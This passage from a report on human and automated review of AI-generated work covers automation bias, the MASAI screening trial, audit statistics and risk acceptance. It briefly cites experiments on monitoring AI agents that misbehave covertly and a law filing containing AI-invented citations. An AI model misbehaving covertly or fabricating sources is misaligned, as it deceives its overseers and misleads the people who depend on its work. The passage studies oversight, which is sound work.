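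These percentages are shares of the failures, so they don't show how often a pipeline fails or how much harm each type of failure does. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applied the same catalogue to agents that investigate technical problems. For one model, incorrect verification occurred in 66% of the failed runs and 14% of the successful ones. But part of that difference follows from the definition, since a system that approves its own wrong answer has verified it incorrectly.

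Pitre and colleagues provide a newer count, from 3,211 debates that ended in a wrong answer. The models failed to recover from an error in 94.9% of these debates, and something went wrong in how they reached agreement in 83.4%. The first figure is to be expected, since a group that ends up wrong has nearly always failed to correct something, so the successful debates are more informative. Of the 500 successful debates examined, 91.2% also contained at least one error. Reasoning errors were equally common in failed and successful debates (35% of each), but the models failed to recover from an error in 94% of the failed debates and 37% of the successful ones.

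If that pattern holds for review pipelines, a company would gain more from ensuring that corrections reach the final version than from trying to prevent every initial mistake. But debates between models only roughly resemble a pipeline with fixed tests and a person at the end.

AI models did most of the labelling in these counts. Pitre and colleagues compared their automatic labels with human ones and found close agreement, especially for the broad categories. But *MAESTRO* reports that AI judges given the same final answers could disagree about why a run had failed. A company that uses a model to investigate its escaped defects should therefore have a person confirm the cause before changing the pipeline.

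### Dormant faults in conventional systems

Layered safeguards also fail without AI. *The Ineliminable Anchor* argues that accidents can arise from interactions between parts that each work as designed, so checking the parts can't replace checking the whole system. A recent outage at Microsoft happened when a hidden defect combined with conditions that would have been harmless without it.

On 12 November 2026, Outlook, Teams and other Microsoft services failed around the world. Microsoft's *Post Incident Report* (2026) traces the failure to a Windows defect in the gateway servers that carry traffic for its email service. The defect affected only a configuration used by that service and was absent from standard Windows. Three conditions together triggered it: planned maintenance had reduced capacity, Microsoft had moved Teams traffic onto the same gateways, and North American use was at its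 daily peak. According to Microsoft, the system would normally have handled all three at once.

The faulty change had passed Microsoft's tests and then run worldwide for more than three months without trouble. Spiker (2026) reports in *Microsoft Explains 'Cascading Failure' That Caused Global Outlook Outage* that the test labs used a different mix of traffic and equipment from the live service. The defect was worse on newer machines with more processing cores, while the tests had concentrated on less powerful ones. At the worst point, more than 80% of the servers in the gateway stopped responding.

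This is the model gap that Sion and April describe between the assumed environment and the real one. More tests in the same labs might never have closed it. The three months of normal service were also weak evidence, because they had not included this combination of load and reduced capacity. A company can record the traffic, hardware and capacity under which it tested a release, and test again when any of them changes substantially. The Teams traffic moved about 15 hours before the outage, so under such a rule Microsoft would have had to run a new test before the switch.

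## What human review adds

A human reviewer at the end of a pipeline is one more check, and a company can judge it as it would a reviewing model, by how many defects the reviewer misses, how much good work they reject, and how much the review costs. Few companies have this data for their own staff. METR found that maintainers rejected nearly a third of the human-written fixes their own projects had once merged, which is a good reason to collect these figures.

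People can still catch errors that the other checks miss. A claims handler may know that a client uses "storm damage" in an unusual sense that nobody wrote into the specification. A person may also notice the models' mistakes because they tend to make different ones, but this is less likely if they see two approvals before opening the document.

### Deferring to the machine

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny. People with an imperfect aid overlook problems that it fails to flag, and they follow its advice when it is wrong. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) cites a research review by Parasuraman and Manzey, who found that experts make both mistakes and that training and instructions had not prevented them, which suggests that telling staff to be careful is a weak main safeguard for a company.

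Studies of code review show that automated comments can steer human reviewers. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) summarises a controlled study in which expert developers received reviews written by a language model. The reviews redirected the developers' attention. The developers found more low-severity problems but not more high-severity ones, and they didn't save time or feel more confident. The paper also cites an industrial study of 4,335 pull requests, in which developers acted on many automated comments but pull requests took longer to close on average. A reviewer who starts from a model's list of objections may therefore spend the review on that list.

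Knowing that a machine wrote the code seems to help developers check and repair it. Jarmak describes a laboratory study by Tang and colleagues in which 28 developers worked with short pieces of code. The developers could not reliably recognise machine-generated code. When the researchers told them which code was machine-generated, they searched and verified more and made better repairs, but their mental workload also rose. Jarmak warns that the effect may wear off in a company where almost every change is labelled as machine-generated.

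These experiments are small, and most predate agents that work alone for hours. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) still lists reviewers' automation bias and fatigue when checking agents' pull requests as subjects for future controlled studies.

Readers' attention also tends to drift when defects are rare. If 52 defective summaries remain among the 9,552 that the insurer's models pass, a reader will encounter one in every 184. At five minutes a summary, that is one defect every 15 hours, or about two working days. If better automated checks left only 20 defects, the gap would grow to a full working week. Some companies plant known defects among the real items to give readers something to find and to measure how many they catch.

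### A law firm's second review

On 9 April 2026, the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell filed an emergency motion in a New York bankruptcy court on behalf of the liquidators of Prince Global Holdings. Nine days later, Sullivan & Cromwell (2026) wrote to the judge to admit that the motion contained citations and quotations invented by AI.

The firm had the safeguards that most advice recommends. It gives lawyers access to AI tools only after they complete two training modules, and it tracks completion. It trains them to "trust nothing and verify everything", and its office manual requires them to check every citation independently. The firm told the judge that its staff had not followed the AI policies. Its general citation review then missed the AI's errors, along with others that seem to have been at least partly human.

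The opposing law firm, Boies Schiller Flexner, found the problems. According to Legal Cheek, it told the court that the motion misquoted the Bankruptcy Code, misdescribed authorities and cited a case that did not exist. Above the Law's *Sullivan & Cromwell Files Emergency ‘Please Don’t Sanction Us’* reports roughly 40 corrections across the motion and related documents, though Sullivan & Cromwell attributes some of them to clerical mistakes.

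Above the Law suggests that lawyers take a "slightly lighter red pen" to text that already looks finished. That fits the research on automation bias, but the firm did not disclose who did the second review, how long they had, or whether they opened the cited cases. People outside the firm also don't know how many false citations the same procedure has stopped in other filings.

The case does show that a company learns little from a record of completed training. The firm could prove that its lawyers knew the rule, but the procedure it described would not have blocked a filing when someone ignored the rule. The case also shows that people can catch these errors. The opposing lawyers had a strong reason to look for faults, while a reviewer inside the firm, working for a colleague under an emergency deadline, may have had strong reasons not to. But opposing lawyers are also an unreliable check,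 since those in the California case apparently missed nearly two dozen fabricated quotations.

### A trial that replaced one of two readers

The best evidence on replacing human reading with software comes from breast cancer screening. European programmes normally have two radiologists read every mammogram. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the Swedish MASAI trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to double reading or to reading with AI support.

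In the AI group, software gave each scan a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the scans that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. For scores of 8 and above, the software also marked suspicious areas. The radiologists knew the score from the start but had to read the scan before turning on the marks.

*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reports the cancers found and the workload. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) adds the interval cancers, which doctors diagnosed between screening rounds or within two years of the last round.

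| | AI-supported reading | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of all cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Healthy women correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The interval cancer rates correspond to about 82 women in the AI group and 93 in the other group. Screening with AI therefore found 338 of about 420 cancers, which gives the 80.5%. The difference in interval cancers could easily be due to chance. The trial was designed to rule out an increase of more than 20%, and it did. Some interval cancers are not a reader's mistake, because the tumour appeared or became visible only after the scan.

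One radiologist with software did at least as well as two radiologists for most women, with 44% fewer readings. This is strong evidence against assuming that a second human reader always adds more than software. But a radiologist still read every scan, so the trial did not test software alone. Lång, Josefsson and colleagues explain in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* that radiologists also made the final decision about recalling a woman for further tests, partly to satisfy legal requirements. Two radiologists settled difficult cases together.

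The radiologists used that authority. They had instructions to recall every woman whose scan the software ranked in the riskiest 1%, unless the software was obviously wrong. Among roughly the first 40,000 women in the AI group, the software put 490 scans in this category. Radiologists recalled 189 of these women, of whom 136 had cancer, and overruled the software on the other 301. The early analysis could not show how many of those 301 decisions were right.

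Lång and colleagues also tried to use bias to their advantage, expecting radiologists who knew the score to raise fewer false alarms on low-risk scans and miss fewer cancers on high-risk ones. But radiologists may also miss more of the rare cancers among low-risk scans. They found six cancers in the 30,464 scans that scored 1 to 7, or about one in 5,000. The trial did not measure whether radiologists paid less attention to these scans, and Lång and colleagues warn that reliance on the software could grow with time.

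The trial took place at one reading centre, with one make of scanner, one AI system and mostly experienced radiologists. A claims department also differs from a screening programme because the insurer may never hear about an exclusion that a summary left out, whereas Sweden's cancer registry eventually reveals many of the cancers that readers missed.

### What the reading costs

The claims manager could ask people to read all 9,552 summaries that passed both models. At five minutes each, that takes 796 hours a month. The job needs about five full-time people, even if each reads for 160 hours a month with no meetings or holidays. Five minutes may be enough to compare a summary with a short letter, but not with a long policy.

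Suppose a careful reader catches 70% of defects, a round figure for illustration. To avoid reading everything, the manager could read either a random 5% of the released summaries or only the 448 defective summaries that the models flagged, after they have been repaired. As before, one repair in ten fails.

| What people read | Summaries | Hours a month | Defects among them | Defects caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
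| Everything the models passed | 9,552 | 796 | 52 | 36 |
| A random 5% of those | 478 | 40 | 2.6 on average | 1.8 on average |
| Only flagged summaries, after repair | 448 | 37 | 45 | 31 |

Reading only the flagged summaries catches nearly as many defects as reading everything, in about a twentieth of the time. But all 31 defects caught this way are failed repairs. The flagged summaries contain none of the 52 defects that both models missed, so even a careful reader won't find those. The random sample catches very few defects, but it includes some that no model flagged, so it is useful for estimating how many remain.

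Experimental evidence supports concentrating human review on flagged cases. Jarmak cites Kale and colleagues, who tested ways of overseeing AI agents that misbehaved covertly. Sending people only the cases that a monitor flagged raised the detection rate by about 15% over having them oversee everything, when 1% of harmless cases caused false alarms. People have limited attention, and overseeing every case leaves little for each. However, the result comes from one artificial setting, and the gain depends on the monitor flagging the misbehavior.

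The insurer's two models are least useful as a guide when both miss the same thing. For example, if an exclusion appears only in a handwritten note on a scanned page that neither model can read, both models pass a summary that omits it. A claims handler looking at the page might see the note at once.

Sending people only the cases on which the models disagree doesn't solve this. If the models' misses are independent, they disagree on 160 of the 500 defective summaries. At a correlation of 0.4 they disagree on only 96, and if they always miss the same defects, they never disagree about a defective summary. As the misses overlap more, the queue for human review gets shorter and more defects escape. A manager could easily mistake the shorter queue for an improvement.

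In the first 40,000 women in MASAI, 36 of the 244 cancers found in the AI group were on scans that scored below 10. If radiologists had read only the scans that scored 10, they could have missed up to 15% of the cancers they found, though some of those women had also reported symptoms. If they had read every scan that scored 8 or above, they would have skipped three quarters of the scans and missed at most six cancers. A manager can choose between these cutoffs only if the model gives a graded score rather than a pass or fail. An insurer could have its reviewing models score each summary, then have people read the most doubtful ones first and a random sample of the rest to catch mistakes the models missed.

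Some teams already give some work less human review than the rest, without having planned to. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined open-source projects at 224 organisations that develop AI. People other than the author formally reviewed about 80% of the pull requests that showed no sign of AI, but less than 30% of those from accounts that use automation to submit large numbers of pull requests. The overall difference between AI and non-AI work disappeared when the analysis gave each contributor equal weight, so the heavy users may account for much of it.

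### Designing the review screen

If people can read only some of the work, their review tools matter more. Jarmak's main advice is to make checking take less effort than accepting without a check. For a change to how a payment service retries failed requests, the screen should show the maximum number of attempts, which errors trigger another try, and a test that runs the service through a failure and recovery. A paragraph explaining why the change is safe gives the reviewer little to test. For an insurance summary, the screen could put each claimed exclusion next to the sentence in the policy that supports it.

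The principle has good experimental support. In five experiments by Vasconcelos and colleagues, people relied less on wrong AI output when checking took less effort or when mistakes cost more. Explanations helped only when they made checking more worthwhile. However, nobody has tested the screens that Jarmak proposes for approving agents' code.

Jarmak also recommends interrupting people when they are about to accept a model's answer. A reviewer might have to record their own answer before seeing the model's, or name the evidence that persuaded them. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested such interruptions on 199 people and found that they reduced reliance on wrong advice where explanations had not, but did not eliminate it. Participants gave the most effective versions the worst ratings, so a company that chooses its review tools by staff satisfaction will tend to drop the most effective ones.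 The benefit went mainly to people who enjoy effortful thinking.

Interrupting every decision would be burdensome, so Jarmak suggests interrupting people when they are moving quickly through work they believe they understand. Jarmak bases this advice on a study of 20 programmers accepting short code suggestions. Jarmak grades the evidence for each recommendation and concedes that researchers have rarely tested whether findings like these apply to agents that edit many files on their own.

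### Keeping people able to check

Reviewers also need skills they may lose once machines do most of the checking. Gan and Gan cite a colonoscopy study at several hospitals by Budzyń and colleagues. After doctors began using AI to help spot adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, the share of colonoscopies without AI in which they found at least one fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The study was observational, so different patients or less effort could explain some of the drop. In a test of 126 airline pilots, recent practice was a better predictor of how well they flew an approach by hand than total experience was.

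Gan and Gan built a mathematical model of how an organisation might let this happen even if it plans sensibly. They measure the ability to tell bad work from good with d′ (pronounced "d prime"), a standard index that is zero for someone who is guessing. In the model, the squares add up:

d′² = what an untrained person notices + trained skill + what the automated checker contributes

If reviewers wrongly reject 5% of good items, they detect a share Φ(d′ − 1.645) of the errors, where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve below x. In the example with the best checker, the three terms are 0.25, 0.48 and 16. They add up to 16.73, so d′ is 4.09 and reviewers detect 99.3% of errors. When the checker fails, the sum drops to 0.73, d′ drops to 0.85, and reviewers detect 21.5% of errors.

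Trained skill is so low in that example because the organisation chose not to pay for it. Extra skill prevents few errors while an excellent checker is working, so the harm avoided doesn't justify the cost of more practice. With a weaker checker, practice prevents more harm, so the organisation keeps more of it.

| Checker | Share of routine work kept for practice | Errors detected with the checker | Errors detected when it first fails | Ten periods later |
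|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 100% | 86.8% | 75.0% | 77.8% |
| Medium | 31% | 91.1% | 50.0% | 74.6% |
| Strong | 0% | 99.3% | 21.5% | 71.5% |

These numbers come from a simulation. Over a long period that includes failures, the organisation with the strong checker still does better, missing 8.8% of errors compared with 15.0% for the one with the weak checker. Gan and Gan worry about a company that names its staff as the backup without knowing whether they could do the job. Retraining after a failure comes too late for the first decisions. If a tenth of skill fades each period and training takes four periods to work, the company must start with about 1.37 times the skill it needs (1/0.9³).

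A cheaper emergency measure in the model is to accept more false alarms. If the company with the strong checker accepts them on 20% of good items instead of 5%, its staff detect 50.6% of errors when the checker fails. The insurer could likewise hold back more of the doubtful summaries while a reviewing model is unavailable, or stop releasing summaries until it returns.

For the longer term, Gan and Gan propose adapting the rules for nuclear reactor operators. To keep an active licence, an operator must work at least seven eight-hour or five twelve-hour shifts in a quarter, and anyone who falls short must complete 40 supervised hours before returning. Operators also take an annual test. Similarly, reviewers would have to do a minimum amount of checking without AI, regularly take an unaided test on cases with known answers, and work under supervision if they fell below the minimum.

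Gan and Gan present this package as a proposal, and nobody has tested whether it keeps reviewers skilled. They suggest introducing a checking tool to teams in random order and measuring reviewers' unaided performance over time. Such tests need to be large, because in their example even 100 faulty and 100 sound cases would be too few to detect the loss of skill over one period.

The same tests could reveal automation bias. If people and the checker contribute independent evidence, the d′² of people using the checker should equal their unaided d′² plus the checker's d′². A lower figure means that their evidence overlaps, or that people are deferring to the checker instead of using what they know.

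### When a person's review counts

Before relying on a reviewer's approval, whoever signs the release should compare the reviewer's available hours with the number of items to check. If one reader had 40 hours for the month's batch of 9,552 summaries, they could give at most 480 of them a five-minute reading, and the sign-off should state that number. Deadlines can also make mistakes worse. Jarmak cites a study of pathologists by Rosbach and colleagues in which time pressure made errors from automation bias more severe, though not more frequent.

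The reviewer also needs access to the source material and has to open it. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists judged reviews of papers from the Nature family of journals. One scientist praised an AI reviewer for finding a possible error in a paper's code and said that a human reviewer "would not open up the raw code". Another thought an AI criticism was correct but admitted they had not read all the code. A third checked an AI criticism with Claude Code, another AI tool, which makes the human verdict less independent than it looks. A review record should therefore list the sources the person opened and the tools they used.

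Reviewers need to be able to catch the particular errors at stake. A good programmer may not know how the insurer's policies define flood damage, and a claims handler may not notice that two payments share a key. The most direct evidence of a reviewer's competence is a recent test on similar cases, taken without the reviewing model's help.

A reviewer who can't stop a release can only observe it. Jarmak built a queue that was supposed to hold an agent's actions until a person approved them, but an audit found that some scripts kept running when a required component was missing. Jarmak also cites Green, who compared 41 government policies on human oversight with research on how people use such systems and concluded that people generally could not do what the policies required. A company can test its approval step by rejecting a harmless item in a safe copy of the system and checking that the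 item is blocked.

Finally, the company should record each refusal and the reason for it. If five people shared the insurer's 9,552 summaries equally, each would read about 1,910 in a month, including roughly ten defective ones. Someone who caught 70% of the defective summaries would refuse about seven, and would have less than a one in a thousand chance of refusing none. If a reviewer does go a month without a refusal, the company should question how carefully they are reading or whether the estimate of 52 defects is right. The record should also include work that the reviewer corrected before approving it. In Jarmak's example, a reviewer fixes every database query and then approves it, so the agent has a perfect approval rate even though it can't safely work alone.

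## Estimating the errors that remain

Under the assumed catch rates and correlation, 52 (0.54%) of the 9,552 summaries that pass both of the insurer's reviewing models each month are defective. The claims manager doesn't know the actual catch rates or correlation, and the list of approvals would look much the same whether 5 of them were wrong or 100. The 448 flagged summaries need a separate estimate, since they may contain failed repairs.

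### Auditing a random sample

The most direct method is to have people compare a random sample of the released summaries with the source documents. If they read 300 and find no defects, the defect rate could still be well above zero. A short calculation gives a plausible upper limit.

If a share p of the released summaries is defective, a randomly chosen summary is sound with probability 1 − p, and n of them are all sound with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p that would give a clean audit only a 5% chance:

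(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

This is the rule of three. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* derives the exact bound, 1 − 0.05^(1/n), for medical trials. For 300 summaries, the exact bound is 0.99% and the rule of three gives 1%. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995), Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues recommend the rule to surgeons for samples above 30, because a surgeon who has never seen a complication may wrongly conclude that it doesn't happen.

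After a clean audit of 300, the defect rate could therefore still be about 1%, or some 96 defects a month. This is an upper bound rather than a best guess, and here it is nearly twice the true number. If the rate were above 1%, at least 95% of such audits would find a defect.

At the true rate of 0.54%, the chance that an audit finds no defects is 0.9946³⁰⁰, or about one in five. A manager who runs five monthly audits and reports only the best has about a two in three chance of reporting no defects. The company should fix the sample size in advance and report every result. If the auditors find one defect in 300, the upper bound rises to about 1.6%, and if they find two, it rises to about 2.1%.

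To bound the rate at 0.1%, auditors would need to read about 3,000 summaries and find no defects, which would take 250 hours at five minutes each. The insurer could not get that result from an honest audit, because 3,000 of its summaries would contain about 16 defects. Even a pipeline with a true rate of 0.05%, half the target, would produce a defect-free sample of that size only 22% of the time. A company that wants to demonstrate a low rate therefore needs a pipeline whose true rate is several times lower than the one it hopes to show.

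Regular audits are still useful when they find defects. Auditing 300 summaries a month would find about 20 defects in 3,600 summaries over a year, which would put the defect rate between roughly 0.3% and 0.9%.

All these figures assume that the auditors notice every defect. For medical trials that report no harm, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking how thoroughly the researchers looked for it, as well as how many patients they studied and for how long. If the insurer's auditors catch only 70% of defects, a clean audit of 300 puts the upper limit on the defect rate at 1.4%, or about 136 defects a month, and nearly one audit in three will be clean. A second person can reread part of the sample to estimate how many defects the first one misses, though both may miss the same ones.

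### Planting known defects

A company can measure its checks faster by planting defects and counting how many the checks catch. Suppose the insurer puts one defect into each of 50 sound summaries and one of its reviewing models flags 40 of them. The estimated catch rate is 80%, with a 95% interval of roughly 66% to 90%. Planting four times as many defects would about halve the width of that interval.

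The catch rate gives an estimate of the missed defects. If the same model flagged 400 real defects during the month, the batch probably contained about 400 ÷ 0.8 = 500, so the model missed about 100. Using the ends of the interval instead of 0.8 gives a range of about 45 to 200 missed defects.

To estimate how many defects both models miss, the insurer has to run the planted defects through both, because the models miss some of the same ones. If the two models together catch 45 of the 50, the estimate is 448 ÷ 0.9 = 498 defects in all, with 50 missed. This is very close to the truth, although the interval for missed defects runs from about 15 to about 125.

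This works only if the planted defects are about as hard to catch as the real ones, and they may well be easier. Whoever plants a defect has to think of it, and will tend to think of the kinds that the checks already cover. A planted defect is usually one small change to a sound text, which can leave a visible contradiction with the next sentence. A model that misreads a policy may instead write a whole summary that fits the misreading. If the planted defects were so easy that the two models caught 49 of 50, the insurer would estimate only 9 missed defects.

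Gan and Gan recommend planting errors when real ones are too rare to test on, but they note that the results apply only to the kinds of error planted. An insurer that plants wrong dates and amounts, for example, does not learn how well its checks catch missing exclusions. They also recommend counting false alarms, because a reviewer that rejected everything would otherwise get a perfect score.

The insurer can make the test more realistic by reusing real defects that auditors or claims staff have found, but those defects have already escaped once, so they are probably harder than average for the same models to catch. The insurer could run both sets of defects and treat the two catch rates as a rough range. It also needs to plant the defects in copies and make sure none of the copies reaches the people who decide claims.

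### Comparing what two reviewers catch

Capture-recapture, a method ecologists use to count animals, requires no planted defects and no extra reading. They catch and mark some fish, release them, and later check what share of a second catch is marked. If half the second catch is marked, the first catch probably included about half the fish in the lake.

The insurer's two models each catch 400 defects, and 352 of these are the same. The first model therefore caught 352 of the second model's 400, or 88%. If it catches 88% of all defects, the batch contains

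400 × 400 ÷ 352 = 455 defects

Together the models caught 448, so the method implies that they missed only 6 or 7. They actually missed 52.

The error comes from treating the defects the second model caught as a fair sample of all the defects. Both models tend to catch the easy ones, so the defects the second model caught were easier than average for the first model too. The first model found 88% of those but only 80% of the full 500.

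More correlation makes the estimate look better while the true result gets worse.

| Correlation between misses | Defects both models catch | Estimated misses | Actual misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 320 | 20 | 20 |
| 0.2 | 336 | 12 | 36 |
| 0.4 | 352 | 6 or 7 | 52 |
| 0.6 | 368 | 3 | 68 |
| 1 | 400 | 0 | 100 |

If the models tend to miss the same errors, as studies usually find, capture-recapture underestimates how many errors remain. A manager can use the estimate as a minimum. A high estimate is a good reason to stop the release, but a low one doesn't show that few errors remain.

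More elaborate statistical methods have the same problem. Gorbett and colleagues used film reviews to test a long-established method that estimates error rates from agreement alone, and it underestimated shared errors for most pairs of models. They also prove that, without correct answers, no calculation can rule out that everything two models both accepted is false, so someone has to find the correct answers for at least some items.

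The models' confidence can help reviewers choose which items to read. Gorbett and colleagues ranked the claims that both models accepted by the lower of the two readout confidences. Among the least confident tenth, 23% of the claims were false, compared with 10% overall. An insurer could read its least confident approvals to catch more defects, but it should not add these targeted checks to the results of its random audit, because they would make the overall defect rate look too high.

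### How much harm the defects could do

Suppose 50 of the 52 escaped defects cost the insurer $100 each to fix, and the other two each cause it to pay $100,000 on a claim that the policy excluded. The expected loss is $205,000, and those two defects account for 98% of it. A random audit of 300 summaries has only about a 6% chance of including either of them.

The auditors should therefore count each severity class separately. If they find two misspelled names and no missed exclusions, the 95% upper bound for missed exclusions is still 1%. They can also sample more heavily where mistakes would cost most. Suppose 500 of the released summaries concern very large claims. If auditors read 300 of them and find no defects, the rule of three gives an upper bound of about five defects among the 500.

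### When an old estimate stops applying

Ten clean monthly audits of 300 summaries each amount to one clean audit of 3,000 only if the pipeline and the documents have stayed the same. A new version of either reviewing model, a lower effort setting, a rewritten instruction or a change in what customers send could change the defect rate. Suppose 9% of the summaries come from scanned pages and 3% of those are defective, while the rate for typed documents is 0.3%. The overall rate is 0.54%. If a storm brings in many handwritten forms and the scanned share rises to 30%, the overall rate about doubles to 1.1%, even though the pipeline hasn't changed.

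Each estimate should therefore record the model versions, settings and mix of documents behind it. After a substantial change, the company can immediately rerun its tests with planted defects and start a new count of audited summaries. Gan and Gan also recommend repeating a checker's test on fresh cases from current work, because a lower score can reveal a loss of accuracy before anyone reports a failure.

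Complaints and corrections after release are also evidence, but a poor basis for estimating the error rate. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, regulatory guidance tells drug companies not to estimate how common a side effect is from the reports that doctors and patients choose to send in. If claims staff notice and report one in ten defective summaries, five reports mean about 50 defects, but the insurer doesn't know what fraction is reported. A missed exclusion may never produce a complaint, since an overpaid customer has little reason to object.

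Reports are better for finding kinds of defect that nobody thought to plant or check for. A sudden rise in reports is also a reason to audit again immediately.

### Failures too rare to sample

Sampling works for an insurer that can tolerate a few defects in a thousand, but not when a single error could kill people and the acceptable rate is one in a million or lower. By the rule of three, showing that the error rate is no higher than one in a million requires checking 3 million outputs and finding no errors. The insurer would need 26 years to produce that many summaries, and people would need 250,000 hours to read them.

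Engineers of aircraft and nuclear plants faced this problem long before language models existed. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a system allowed a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Such a system would run for about 10 billion hours, on average, before its first failure. They calculated how long engineers should expect to test several copies at once before one failed.

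| Copies on test | Expected time to the first failure |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.14 million years |
| 10 | 114,000 years |
| 100 | 11,400 years |
| 10,000 | 114 years |

Even these times are too short for a reliable estimate, since one failure provides little information about the failure rate. Butler and Finelli add that the cost of such systems rarely allows more than ten copies.

They also rejected two shortcuts. The first is to plot how the failure rate falls as engineers remove bugs, then extend the line. In one program, the line reached the required rate only after 23 bugs, and finding the last of those would have taken about 340,000 years. The second is to run three separately written versions and assume that they fail independently. If each version fails about once in 100,000 hours, independence implies that two will fail together about three times in 10 billion hours. But if two actually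 fail together once in 10 million hours, engineers could test for a century, probably see no joint failure, and then claim that the system is hundreds of times more reliable than it is.

Systems that receive inputs rarely but that engineers can test quickly are an exception. On the same assumptions, a system that handles one input a day would need 1.3 years of testing if each test took a tenth of a second. Many AI pipelines can also run quickly on stored inputs, but somebody or something has to judge each result, and judging the insurer's summaries takes far longer than generating them.

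In *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993), Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion about a wider range of evidence, including good engineering practice and backup systems. They found that combining several kinds of evidence supports stronger claims, but that the result could still fall short of some real requirements by several orders of magnitude. In that case people can decline to use the system, use it with limited confidence, or openly set a less demanding requirement. In their 2011 retrospective, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, they stood by this conclusion but noted that cheap computing had made far more testing possible. The doubt is then whether the test software and the judge of correctness can be trusted. They also denied having set one numerical limit for every system, since the limit depends on the system and the evidence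 available.

*Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* reports that IEC 61508, an international standard for safety systems, highly recommends statistical testing at its most demanding level while acknowledging that such tests can hardly demonstrate extreme reliability.

The most developed reply combines testing with proof. *Reasoning about the Reliability of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2011) starts from the Sizewell B nuclear plant in Britain, where either of two systems can shut down the reactor. The main system has about 100,000 lines of code, and its designers had to show that it would fail at most once in 1,000 demands. The backup is hard-wired and so simple that it might have no design faults.

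Littlewood and Rushby ask for the probability that the backup is imperfect, meaning that it would ever fail because of a design fault. They assume the worst, that an imperfect backup fails whenever the main system does. The whole arrangement then fails only if the main system fails and the backup is imperfect, so

probability of failure ≤ P(main system fails) × P(backup is imperfect)

Engineers can multiply the main system's probability of failure by the probability that the backup is imperfect. They can't multiply the failure rates of two complex programs in this way, because a demand that is hard for one is often hard for the other. Whether the backup is perfect doesn't vary from one demand to the next, so a hard demand makes the main system likelier to fail but doesn't change the probability that the backup is imperfect. Rushby (2009), in *Software Verification and System Assurance*, presents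 the probability of imperfection as a bridge between proofs of correctness and figures for reliability. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, in *Modeling the probability of failure on demand*, later extended the argument to a backup that is only "quasi-perfect".

Both systems can still fail from a shared cause, such as a misunderstood requirement, so Littlewood and Rushby add a separate term for that risk. They suggest 1 in 100,000 as a cautious value for this term in systems like a reactor's. They consider random testing feasible for failure rates down to about 1 in 10,000, which by the rule of three takes 30,000 trials without a failure.

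The payment service could use the same design. Suppose tests show that the AI-written service wrongly attempts a second charge in at most one retry in 10,000, or 100 in a million. A short, formally proved program blocks any second charge with the same key, and assessors put the chance that this program is flawed at one in 100. Multiplying the two gives one in a million, and adding 10 in a million for shared causes brings the total to 11 in a million, nearly all of it from the shared causes. For example, if the specification wrongly ties the key to the login session, both programs will let the second charge through, and the proof will still be valid. The estimate of 10 in a million would be hard to defend if one model wrote both programs from an ambiguous specification.

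The figure of one in 100 is also a judgement. Littlewood and Strigini complain that nobody collects data on how often "proved" properties turn out to be false. If the guard fails even once in testing, that disproves the claim that it is perfect, and engineers have to replace it.

No short program can prove that an insurance summary mentions every exclusion, so the claims manager can't rely on one. Another approach is to limit the harm a failure can cause. Bishop's *Does Software have to be Ultra Reliable in Safety Critical Systems?* questions whether safety requires the software itself to be extremely reliable, given that testing can't demonstrate such reliability. The insurer could require a claims handler to read the policy itself before approving any payment above a set amount. An exclusion missing from the summary would then cause a large loss only if the handler also overlooked it.

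## Who may accept the remaining risk

Suppose the claims manager estimates that about 52 of the month's 9,552 summaries are defective. Whether to release the batch depends on how much harm the insurer is willing to risk and on who would suffer it. Security officials, weapons engineers and makers of medical devices have faced the same kind of decision for decades and have written rules about who may make it.

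### What existing rules require

The strictest rule is in SP 800-37, a guide from the US government's standards institute, NIST, on how federal agencies should manage the security and privacy risks of their computer systems. Each system has an authorizing official, a senior manager who usually controls its budget or runs the work it supports. Only this official may accept the risk of operating the system. A designated representative may do almost everything else, including working out how large the risk is, but may not make the final decision or sign the document that records it. In federal agencies, the official must be a government employee, not a contractor.

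The official bases the decision on plans describing the system's safeguards, assessors' reports on whether those safeguards work, and a list of known weaknesses with a schedule for fixing them. The official also decides how independent the assessors must be. Before signing, the official consults whoever manages risk for the whole agency, since a weakness in one system can endanger others. The signed decision states the conditions of use, when the approval expires, and which events should trigger a review. If the official refuses approval, a system already running has to stop.

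NIST allows extensive automation around this decision. Once a system has passed one complete review, an agency with good monitoring can move to "ongoing authorization", in which software sends the official regular reports and the approval needs no end date. The guide also mentions an "automated authorization decision", whose terms software can communicate. The official must still review the reports at set intervals, and remains accountable for understanding and accepting the risk. Each agency chooses how formally the official acknowledges this, so in a careless agency the acknowledgement could be just a click on a dashboard.

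The US military has people of different ranks accept different levels of risk. Its safety standard, MIL-STD-882E, rates each hazard by combining how severe an accident would be with how likely it is. The current edition, the U.S. Air Force's *Standard Practice System Safety* (2023), leaves who may accept each level to separate instructions, and the Department of Defense's *DoDI 5000.88* (2020) sets the ranks.

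| Risk level | Who may accept it | Must the users' representative agree? |
|---|---|---|
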